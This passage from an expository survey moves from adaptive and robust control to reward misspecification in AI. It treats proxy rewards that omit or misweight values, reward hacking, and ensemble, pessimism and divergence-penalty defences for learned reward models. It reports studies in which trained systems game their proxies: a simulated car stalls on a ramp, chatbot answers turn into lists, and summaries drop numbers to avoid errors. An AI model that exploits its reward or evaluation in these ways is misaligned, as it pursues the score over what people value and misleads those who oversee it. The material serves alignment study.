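Without the lag, gains of $k_y = -1$ and $k_r = 1.5$ would make the plant match the reference model exactly. Rohrs and colleagues started the gains at −0.65 and 1.14, where the plant is stable even with the lag, and applied the command $r = 0.3 + 1.85 \sin 16.1t$. The gains and the output swings grew steadily, and then the system became violently unstable within a 20-second simulation.

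The adjustment rule works only if raising $k_r$ moves the output in roughly the same direction as the command. It does in the designer's model, where the output is never more than a quarter of a cycle behind. At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the lag brings the delay to half a cycle, so the output swings down as the command swings up. Because the output is then too low, the rule raises $k_r$, which makes the output swing further in the wrong direction. When Rohrs and colleagues used a command at 8 radians per second, where the delay is less than half a cycle, the system settled.

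Disturbances are harder for a designer to avoid than fast commands. With a constant command of 2 and a ripple of $0.5 \sin 8t$ added to the output, the output seemed to settle, but $k_y$ drifted slowly until the controller became unstable. None of the algorithms tested with constant commands could stop this drift, whatever the ripple's frequency. A smaller ripple only delayed the failure.

The drift is fatal because the lag that the designer left out limits how negative the gain $k_y$ can safely be. The designer's model is stable at any fixed negative $k_y$, and a more negative value only makes the output settle faster. Every negative gain had counted as safe in the proofs, but with the lag included, the plant becomes unstable once $k_y$ passes about −17.

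Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) had concluded in an earlier report with the same title that such algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other control methods. The 1985 version was milder, accepting them where engineers could guarantee stability by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable.

Karl Johan Åström, a founder of the field, disputed the diagnosis in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. He argued that a constant command carries only enough information to determine one parameter. A controller that adjusts two can end up anywhere along a curve of equally good pairs, and disturbances push it along that curve. He summed up his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data". He proposed either using a command that varies slowly and strongly enough to determine both parameters, or stopping the adjustment when the data are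 uninformative.

The two accounts are compatible. The gains wander for the reason Åström gave, and their wandering leads to instability because of the missing lag. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that informative commands help, but warned that a controller might then tolerate only extremely small modelling errors. They also noted that the fast commands in their own failures would have counted as informative by the usual measure.

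### Bounding dynamics that nobody modelled

*Robust control*, a separate branch of control theory, offers an answer that does not require anybody to identify the missing dynamics. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, separates "parameter variations" from "unstructured perturbations", and the second kind is the useful one here. The engineer writes the real plant as $P = P_0(1 + E)$, where $P_0$ is the model and $E$ is everything the model gets wrong. She doesn't need a formula for $E$, only a bound on its size at each frequency $\omega$, $|E(j\omega)| \le W(\omega)$, and an assurance that $E$ is itself stable. If $T$ is the response of the modelled system with its controller in place, the real system is stable whenever

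$$W(\omega)\,|T(j\omega)| < 1 \quad \text{at every frequency.}$$

This is an application of the *small-gain theorem*. A signal that travels round the loop through the error comes back smaller, so it dies away. As Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese explain in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, the set of plants that satisfy such a bound includes models of arbitrarily high order. This set covers omitted delays, sensors and motors as well as wrong parameter values.

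The theorem can be applied to Rohrs's plant with a fixed feedback gain $K$, meaning $k_y = -K$. Suppose the engineer has never heard of the lag but is confident that her model's relative error is at most $0.15\,\omega$, so that it is small for slow signals and may be large for fast ones. Then

$$W(\omega)\,|T(j\omega)| = \frac{0.15\,\omega \cdot 2K}{\sqrt{(1+2K)^2 + \omega^2}} < 0.3K,$$

and the system is stable for every gain up to 3.3, which includes the gain of 1 that the reference model calls for. The real lag satisfies the bound, since its relative error never exceeds $0.131\,\omega$. So does a pure delay of up to 0.15 seconds, a quite different phenomenon. The engineer is protected against both without having thought of either.

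Robust methods can be more cautious than the actual error requires. With Rohrs's lag, the actual limit is a gain of 17, but the engineer has to stay below 3.3 because she must allow for every other plant that meets the bound. Dahleh and colleagues note that if only parameter values are in doubt, a set like this includes far more plants than are possible.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the bound, since with a gain of 3.3, a delay of 0.3 seconds would make the system unstable. It further depends on knowing that the omitted part is stable, so that the model already contains every source of instability in the plant. Flutter violates this second condition, because no stable error term added to a model of a stable deck can reproduce a self-reinforcing motion. Dahleh and colleagues describe other sets, built around a feedback loop, that allow for new instabilities. To use one, an engineer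 at Tacoma would have had to suspect that the deck's movement could alter the forces on it.

These guarantees apply to fixed gains, but an adaptive controller changes its gains as it runs. According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), the remedies that followed either relied on informative commands, as Åström had advised, or modified the adjustment rule. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues modified the rule by capping the gain. The cap must be high enough for the controller to handle every parameter value in the assumed range, but low enough for the omitted dynamics to remain stable at the cap. They proved that, for a defined class of omitted dynamics that includes Rohrs's, a controller with such a cap that adapts only its feedback gain keeps every signal bounded for any bounded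 command.

The result guarantees only that the output stays bounded; the output may no longer converge to the reference model. Someone must also know enough about the omitted dynamics to place the cap. Nguyen's own remedy adds a damping term to the adjustment rule. He uses the formula for the lag to calculate that Rohrs's plant needs a damping setting of at least 0.117. He judges that the various remedies largely reduce the problems but do not eliminate them when the nature of the uncertainty is not completely known.

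### When an omission falls inside the set

A robust method can absorb an omission only if its effect appears in variables the method already models and stays within the assumed bound. Friction at an effort of 4 meets both conditions because it appears as a small shortfall in output. At an effort of 20, friction still appears as lower output, but the shortfall exceeds the bound.

Designers can loosen a bound that is too tight if they accept a lower performance guarantee or a weaker controller, and they can often tell from measurements of the output that it needs loosening. But if the effect appears in no modelled variable, as with flutter, a larger uncertainty set gives no protection. It may even do harm, because the designers give up performance and may wrongly believe that the system is safer.

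This applies to the utility $u$ as well. In all the formulas above, the decision maker is uncertain how the world will behave but takes the value of each outcome as given. If a self-driving car's reward counts only travel time, max-min over every traffic pattern still gives it no reason to slow down for a pedestrian.

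## Reward functions that leave out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analysed how much harm a reward function can do when it leaves out something people value. More recent results show that a reward function that counts everything people value, but gives some of it the wrong weight, can do severe harm too. A wrong weight can also be a milder fault than an omission. If the self-driving car's reward counted pedestrians' safety at half the proper weight, the car would take more risks than people want, but it would still brake.

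### A robot with an incomplete list

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people care about $L$ attributes of the world, and a state $s$ is a list of their values. People's utility $U(s)$ and a cost $C(s)$ both rise whenever any attribute rises. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Nobody can write down all of $U$, so a person gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes. The robot then changes the world gradually until the proxy reward is as high as possible.

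Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. People care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four values to add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system optimises this proxy, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. They found the same eventual loss whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

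They prove that if the robot's changes settle on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose that well-being is missing and ends above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly without changing the proxy reward. Because higher levels of any attribute require more resources, this would free some resources that the robot could use to increase revenue, which would raise the proxy reward. The supposed final state therefore did not have the highest possible proxy reward.

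This argument does not depend on how much people value well-being. But if the proxy gave well-being any positive weight, the argument would fail at its first step, because lowering well-being would reduce the proxy reward.

### The price of an omission and of a wrong weight

How much people lose depends on where the floors are. Suppose that no attribute in the recommendation example can fall below zero. The figures below are not in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper but follow from its formulas. If the proxy gives the attributes weights $w_1$ to $w_4$, the system makes each attribute proportional to its weight, and people get

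$$U = 10\,\frac{w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4}{\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2+w_4^2}}.$$

| Proxy reward | People's utility |
|---|---|
| All four weights correct | 20 |
| One weight doubled | 18.9 |
| One attribute omitted | 17.3 |
| Two attributes omitted | 14.1 |
| One weight ten times too large | 12.8 |

Omitting an attribute is the same as giving it a weight of zero in this formula. This lowers utility more than doubling a weight does, exactly as much as tripling one, and less than a tenfold error. Utility never falls below 10, the value of spending everything on one attribute.

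The loss can grow without limit only if an omitted attribute can keep falling and keeps freeing resources as it falls. The sum of squares rules out the second condition, because a value of −3 uses as much attention as a value of 3. The system would therefore stop lowering the attribute at zero, even if the attribute had no floor.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a cost that keeps falling. People care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, their utility is $x + y$, and the possible states satisfy $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Neth sets beauty's floor at zero, but the same formulas give the results for lower floors:

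| Beauty's floor | Utility if the proxy omits beauty | Utility if the proxy counts happiness double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 6.47 |
| −10 | −5.68 | 6.47 |
| −100 | −95.68 | 6.47 |

When the floor on beauty drops from 0 to −100, the robot that ignores beauty gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 of extra happiness. The robot that overweights happiness stops at a beauty of 2.74, so lowering the floor doesn't affect it. Even if the proxy overweighted happiness a hundredfold, beauty would fall only to −2.3 and utility to 1.97.

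Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a general condition for this kind of loss. For every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\,\}$$

must be *compact*, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if anyone changes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than $u$. This tends to happen when each further unit of an attribute adds less value or takes more resources. The theorem states that the condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in the following sense: for any $u$, however low, a low enough floor on an omitted attribute guarantees that the robot ends with utility of at most $u$.

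To see why, consider the set of all states worth at least $u$ to people. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy reward in the set. From that state, the robot can raise the proxy reward by lowering the omitted attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on something the proxy counts. The states with the highest proxy reward overall therefore lie outside the set, where people get less than $u$. A lower $u$ may need a lower floor, so the loss is finite in any one world, where the floors are fixed.

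### Whether people end up worse off than they began

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail, partly because it is too weak. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the robot that ignores beauty ends at a utility of 4.25. This is a gain for people who started with 2 units of each attribute and a loss for those who started with 3, though compactness holds in both cases. Similarly, in the recommendation example, if all four attributes start at 4, a system that omits one of them raises utility from 16 to 17.3, while a system that omits two lowers it to 14.1.

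In another respect the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Suppose people's utility is $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which lies between 0 and 1. It ranks the states as $x + y$ does, and the robot acts as before. Anyone the robot made worse off under the old utility is also worse off under the new one, but compactness no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's claim of unlimited loss needs a utility without a lower limit, but the weaker claim that the robot leaves people worse off does not.

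To support that ordinary claim, Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds when some omitted attribute starts above its floor and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Since the robot drives omitted attributes to their floors, it must then leave people worse off. The condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, but designers can use it to ask, for example, whether any gain in revenue could make up for losing all of the community's well-being. They can ask such questions only about attributes they have thought of.

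All these results concern the final state. They don't estimate how soon the harm begins, which matters because designers may notice the harm and update the proxy.

### One scale for both faults

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put omitted and misweighted attributes into the same model. They adapt a result that the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991, that employees shift effort from tasks their employer finds hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an AI system divides limited effort among $N$ kinds of quality, and its evaluation covers only $K$ of them. People give quality $i$ the weight $w_i$, the evaluation gives it $r_i$, and the system acts as if its weight were

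$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers it,}\\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

The system has partly absorbed people's own goals, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives its behaviour instead. The ratio $\tilde w_i / w_i$ is lowest for the omitted qualities, because any positive $r_i$ would raise it, so omitting a quality is the extreme case of giving it too little weight. A lower ratio does not always mean more total harm, since a large enough excess weight on something else can do more harm than an omission, as the tenfold error did above.

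Their model is also milder than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, because an omitted attribute keeps some weight. If $\lambda$ were 0.8, the attribute omitted from the recommendation example would keep a fifth of its weight, and people would get 18.4 instead of 17.3. A language model that learned human concerns in earlier training might behave this way, but someone would have to measure $\lambda$ to know.

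Wang and Huang expect omissions to become more common as systems use more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and many pairs add something new to evaluate, such as whether the system used one tool's output properly in the other. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

### Nine faulty rewards in simulation

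Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early experimental evidence. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: driving cars in traffic, setting Covid restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a patient with diabetes. They trained programs of different sizes on each proxy, then scored the programs by a "true" reward they also chose.

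They sorted the proxies into three types. A *misweighted* proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. An *ontological* error uses different quantities to capture the same concept. An error of *scope* measures the right quantity only in some places or at some times. Their table records whether the true reward fell:

| Type of error | Proxies | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
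| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

In one ontological case, the proxy reward for highway traffic was average speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Small programs let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger programs stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars on the highway could keep their speed. This raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp remained stuck. In another case, the Covid proxy left out political cost, and the larger programs imposed restrictions before the public could see signs of infection. Most of the proxies correlated positively with the true reward, so their designers would have had little warning.

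These types only roughly match the division between wrong values and missing factors. Ignoring political cost is an omission, and so is the error of scope, which left out traffic away from the merge. But using speed in place of commuting time is a substitution, and the one harmless ontological proxy added a penalty for shooting that the game's own score does not include.

The table may also understate the harm from misweighting. It marks the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless, but according to the text, longer training on it lowered the true reward after an early rise. One of the researchers also judged 7 of 10 programs from a misweighted merging task to be problematic. That task appears to use the proxy with too small a penalty for acceleration, which the table also marks as harmless. If both count as failures, misweighting did harm in three cases out of four, as often as the ontological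 errors. The nine proxies can't show which kind of error does more harm, because the researchers chose how wrong to make each weight.

### Rewards that count everything and still fail

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) changed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model so that the proxy includes every attribute people care about. This *tradeoff proxy* rises with each attribute, but it may trade one against another at different rates than people would. If the set of possible states is bounded, a system that maximises such a proxy ends on the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that maximising some tradeoff proxy will leave people with a utility of $\eta$ or less if and only if some state on the frontier has a utility of $\eta$ or less.

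A hypothetical system runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction. At one end of the frontier, the number of meals is as high as possible and satisfaction is zero. Even a proxy that rises with satisfaction can lead there. In the recommendation example, the worst state on the frontier is worth 10. A system that omits three attributes ends in that state, and a system that gives one attribute too much weight ends arbitrarily close to it if the weight is large enough.

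Cross and colleagues also study proxies that match people's values almost everywhere. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches and so four possible settings. People value the best setting at 0.9 and the one that makes the trains crash at 0. A proxy might match people's values for three settings but give the crash a value of 1. A system that maximises this proxy will crash the trains. They prove that, in continuous worlds, no test of average agreement, however strict, excludes every catastrophic proxy, because a proxy can match people's values everywhere except for a thin spike at the worst state.

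These proofs show that such proxies exist, but they do not show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call their spike unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. They still recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which choose among the better actions instead of always taking the best.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had found an even stricter result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *hackable* if some change in a system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Over the set of all policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, which rate every policy the same, and those equivalent to the true reward, which rank policies exactly as it does. A proxy that doubles a weight is therefore hackable over that set,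 as is one that omits an attribute. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a more hopeful theorem, which says that, under a mild condition, a finite set of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Hackability also means only that a loss is possible, and in the recommendation example the loss from doubling the weight is 1.1 out of 20.

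A single wrong number can cost far more, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show with a system that moves among three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0. Each time the system tries to leave it, it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ and reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1. From there it can go on to a goal with a large reward $M$, after which it returns to the ordinary state. The best policy is to keep moving, which earns on average

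$$r_* = \frac{\epsilon\,(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}$$

per step. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, that is 0.97.

Suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 5 and gives the other two states their correct rewards. Going round the circuit earns a proxy reward of 1.03 per step, while waiting on the stepping stone earns 5. The system therefore waits there forever, and people get −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above 0.99 for the stepping stone would have the same effect, so an error of 2 is enough. That error is small compared with the goal's reward of 100, but it is about twice what the best policy earns per step.

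Marklund and colleagues think that reward learning is prone to this kind of error. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. The usual method of learning rewards from choices assumes that people judge a short stretch of behaviour by the rewards within it. If people also judge it by where it leads, the method assigns the value of the outcome to the steps that lead there. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward can equal a state's long-term value, up to a constant. The error therefore comes from a factor missing from the model of human choice, and more data of the same kind will not correct it. They cite a program that learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward and stayed at the top of a ladder that it only needed to pass.

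Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information designers would have to give a highly capable system to make its reward safe. They assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another, and prove a minimum number of bits, which is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers must list before the system can attain one of them. They suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. The total depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If an arbitrary reward led to a value of about 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is safe, and the system had a one-in-a-million chance of being able to attain any given outcome, their formula would give a minimum of only about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. Designers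 also reward attributes because attributes let them judge many outcomes at once, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that such generalisation would remove the difficulty.

### When a wrong weight is mild

A wrong weight does little harm when a small change in the weights makes only a small change in what the system does. Suppose two goods share a budget of 10 and people's utility is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, with diminishing returns from each good. An equal split gives the highest utility, 4.47. If the system maximizes the proxy $2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, it buys 8 of the first good and 2 of the second, and people's utility is still 4.24.

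If the designers use the proxy $1.01x + y$ instead, a unit of $x$ always earns more than a unit of $y$. The system spends the whole budget on $x$ and people get 3.16, the same as if the proxy had omitted $y$. The 1% error in the weight only determines which good gets no spending. The proxy includes both goods but lacks diminishing returns, which no choice of weights can supply. So a reward can include everything people value and still leave out a phenomenon because its form is wrong. Marklund and colleagues' stepping stone example is harder to reconcile with the view that misestimated parameters do little harm, because the reward there has the right form and changing one number switches the system from the best policy to the worst.

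Leaving something people value out of a reward function causes harm more reliably than misestimating a parameter. Under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions, if optimization of an incomplete proxy converges, it always drives whatever the proxy omits to its lowest possible value, whereas a proxy that includes everything people value does comparable harm only if its weights are far off, its form is wrong or the system's choices switch abruptly.

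Designers can also guard against a wrong weight by allowing for a range. In the recommendation example, suppose they know only that each of the four weights lies between 0.5 and 2, and they choose the plan with the best worst case. In the worst case every weight is 0.5, so they divide attention equally and people get the full 20, which is ideal here because the true weights happen to be equal. If they leave well-being off the list, they divide attention among the other three attributes and people get 17.3, however wide the ranges are. Adding well-being to the list does not help if its range starts at zero, because in the worst case nobody values it and the plan gives it no attention.

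## Ensembles, pessimism and penalties in learned reward models

The designers in the examples so far wrote their reward functions by hand. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of chatbots train a reward model on people's judgements instead. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the standard method assumes that the rater picks $y_2$ over $y_1$ with probability

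$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Developers then search for answers with high scores. In *best-of-n* selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they train the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers. Either way, an answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and a harder search turns up more of the overrated ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a language model towards kinds of answer that were rare in the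 reward model's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives a clear example, in which a small language model answered school mathematics problems and an open reward model chose among its attempts. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% as the number of attempts grew, then fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study by Gao and colleagues in which the problem persisted whatever the size of the reward model or the amount of training data.

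### Ensembles and the errors their members share

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task. Its score for an answer can be the lowest score that any member gives, or the average score minus the spread:

$$R_{\min}(x,y) = \min_m r_m(x,y), \qquad R_{\text{spread}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - s(x,y),$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the members' scores and $s$ is their standard deviation. The minimum is the max-min rule again, with the members as the uncertainty set. If one member overrates an off-topic answer through some accident of its training and the others do not, the answer loses.

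Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran the central experiment on this idea at Google. Comparisons determine only the difference between two scores, so each ensemble member's scores for a prompt could be shifted by a different constant, which would make the minimum across members meaningless. To prevent this, they added a small training penalty that kept the scores in each pair summing to about zero.

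Researchers trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They turned each one into a reward model five times for each of three tasks, again varying the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. In summarising Reddit posts, the 25 reward models of the largest size agreed with human choices about 71% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Despite this similar accuracy, when two of them picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 57% of the time if they shared their initial training, and 40% if they did not.

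An ensemble can use this disagreement. The table shows how often the summary chosen as the best of 64 beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Every ensemble had five members.

| Reward model | Mean | Mean minus spread | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 85.3% | – | – |
| Ensemble sharing initial training | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Ensemble with separate initial training | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

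Diversity among the ensemble members helped more than combining their scores pessimistically. On this task, the plain mean did at least as well as the pessimistic rules, except with the smallest reward models, where the pessimistic rules did slightly better.

RLHF optimises against the reward model more strongly than best-of-n does, and the ensembles delayed reward hacking under RLHF but did not prevent it. In one test with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. The judge's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when the language model was trained with a single reward model, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when it was trained with the mean score of the more diverse ensemble. The judge was trained on the same human choices as the reward models, so it could share their mistakes. A second judge, a general language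 model that had not seen those choices, detected more reward hacking.

They then looked for specific hacks and found five that the ensembles did not stop. Chatbot answers turned into lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and omitted numbers, because a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

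Lists made up about 8% of the answers that raters preferred and about 8% of those they rejected, so the raters had shown no preference for lists. After training, lists made up roughly half of the answers, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the answers far from the data, where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but underestimate it far from their training data.

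Pessimism didn't help because the ensemble members shared an error. Each member's score is $r_m = r^* + b + e_m$, where $r^*$ is the true quality, $b$ is the shared error and $e_m$ is the member's own error. Suppose a plain answer has a quality of 1.0 and a list has 0.6, $b$ is 0 for the plain answer and 1 for the list, and the members' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.3. The minimum of five such errors averages −0.35, so the minimum score averages about 0.65 for the plain answer and 1.25 for the list. Subtracting the spread also fails, because the members disagree no more about the list than about the plain answer.

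Coste and colleagues, who used artificial labels instead of human choices, had reached a more hopeful conclusion about ensembles. Later theory supports the mixed verdict. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the result of optimising the mean of $n$ reward models approaches, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the result of optimising the average of all reward models that the same process could produce. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only gets closer to the biased result. Like adding data when fitting the straight line to the simple machine, enlarging an ensemble removes the errors that vary from one training run to the next but leaves those that do not.

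### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

An alternative is to ask how unusual an answer is, whether or not reward models disagree about it. Yu and colleagues take the internal features $T(x,y)$ that a reward model computes for an answer and train a second, smaller network $P(x,y)$ to predict them. They train it only on typical answers from the language model. At selection time they lower the score by the prediction error:

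$$r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - c\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $c$ sets the degree of caution. The predictor can only learn how the features vary among the answers it sees. If every typical answer ends with a number in the required format, the predictor never learns what the features look like without one, so it errs when such an answer turns up. The reward model's scores are also likely to be least reliable in directions that its own training data never varied. The method treats error in one network as a warning of error in the other.

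They trained the predictor on school mathematics (GSM8K) and tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any number of attempts, then the accuracy at 512 attempts.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with pessimism | Pessimism alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
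| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the reasoning problems, the reward model was so misleading that accuracy fell almost to zero when answers were chosen by reward. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. The familiarity measure still depended on the reward model's features. With features from a random network as the target, the best accuracy at 512 attempts was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features. A predictor that fitted the features more closely also worked slightly worse, apparently because it could predict the features of unusual answers too.

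Yu and colleagues prove, in a simplified linear setting and under strong conditions, that pessimism's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log n}$. In the experiments, part of the gain came simply from penalizing badly formatted answers. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry first among 1,000 attempts, and pessimism moved it to 996th. The answer had also ignored the required format, which is probably why the predictor flagged it as unusual.

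This kind of pessimism can remove an error that nobody has identified, as long as the error appears only in unfamiliar answers. It does not help when the overrated feature is already common. If a language model's typical answers flatter the user and the reward model overrates flattery, the predictor has been trained on many flattering answers and does not flag them as unfamiliar. Pessimism also penalises excellent answers that are unusual.

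### A penalty for straying from the base distribution

RLHF usually includes a penalty for changing the language model too much. If $\pi_0$ is the base distribution, meaning the answers of the model before RLHF, training looks for the new distribution $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The solution multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. An answer that the base model would never give therefore stays impossible, as in the divergence balls described earlier.

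Because of the exponent, small changes in the strength of the penalty can have large effects. Suppose one worthless answer has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, and the reward model scores it 3 and every other answer 0. The trained model gives that answer 0.2% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 4% with $\lambda = 0.5$, and 69% with $\lambda = 0.3$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show more generally that the loss from training on an imperfect reward depends on the exponential of the reward's error divided by $\lambda$.

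The penalty limits how far training can exploit errors in the reward, whatever their cause, but it doesn't correct them. It also discourages a rare, excellent answer just as much as an equally rare, overrated one with the same score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that even this limited protection can fail. They split the reward into true utility and error, and consider how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small divergence.

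The proof raises the total probability of answers with a reward above some high threshold $t$ to $1/t$, which adds about 1 or more to the average reward. The table gives the divergence this requires for a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding $t$ is originally $1/t^3$, and for a light tail, where it is originally $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | Cost, heavy tail | Cost, light tail |
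|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the penalty shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises, because extreme rewards are not very improbable under the base model. If those extreme rewards come from errors, the trained model can behave like the base model almost all the time, occasionally give a vastly overrated answer, and earn a huge reward with no gain in utility.

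If errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, weakening the penalty instead raises utility without limit, provided that utility has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores. If a model had output the best of these texts 1% of the time, its reward would have risen by less than 0.03, at a divergence of about 13.

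Heavy tails probably do not explain the reward hacking that researchers already see. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails instead. Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go to mediocre answers when only those answers have large errors. The proof for heavy tails also shows only that bad policies exist, and training may not find them. Capping the reward would rule them out, but a stock-trading program with a capped reward would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one, a difference that matters to its owner.

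### When raters differ for unrecorded reasons

Ensembles, pessimism and the divergence penalty all treat the raters' choices as evidence about a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study choices that also depend on *hidden context*, anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model.

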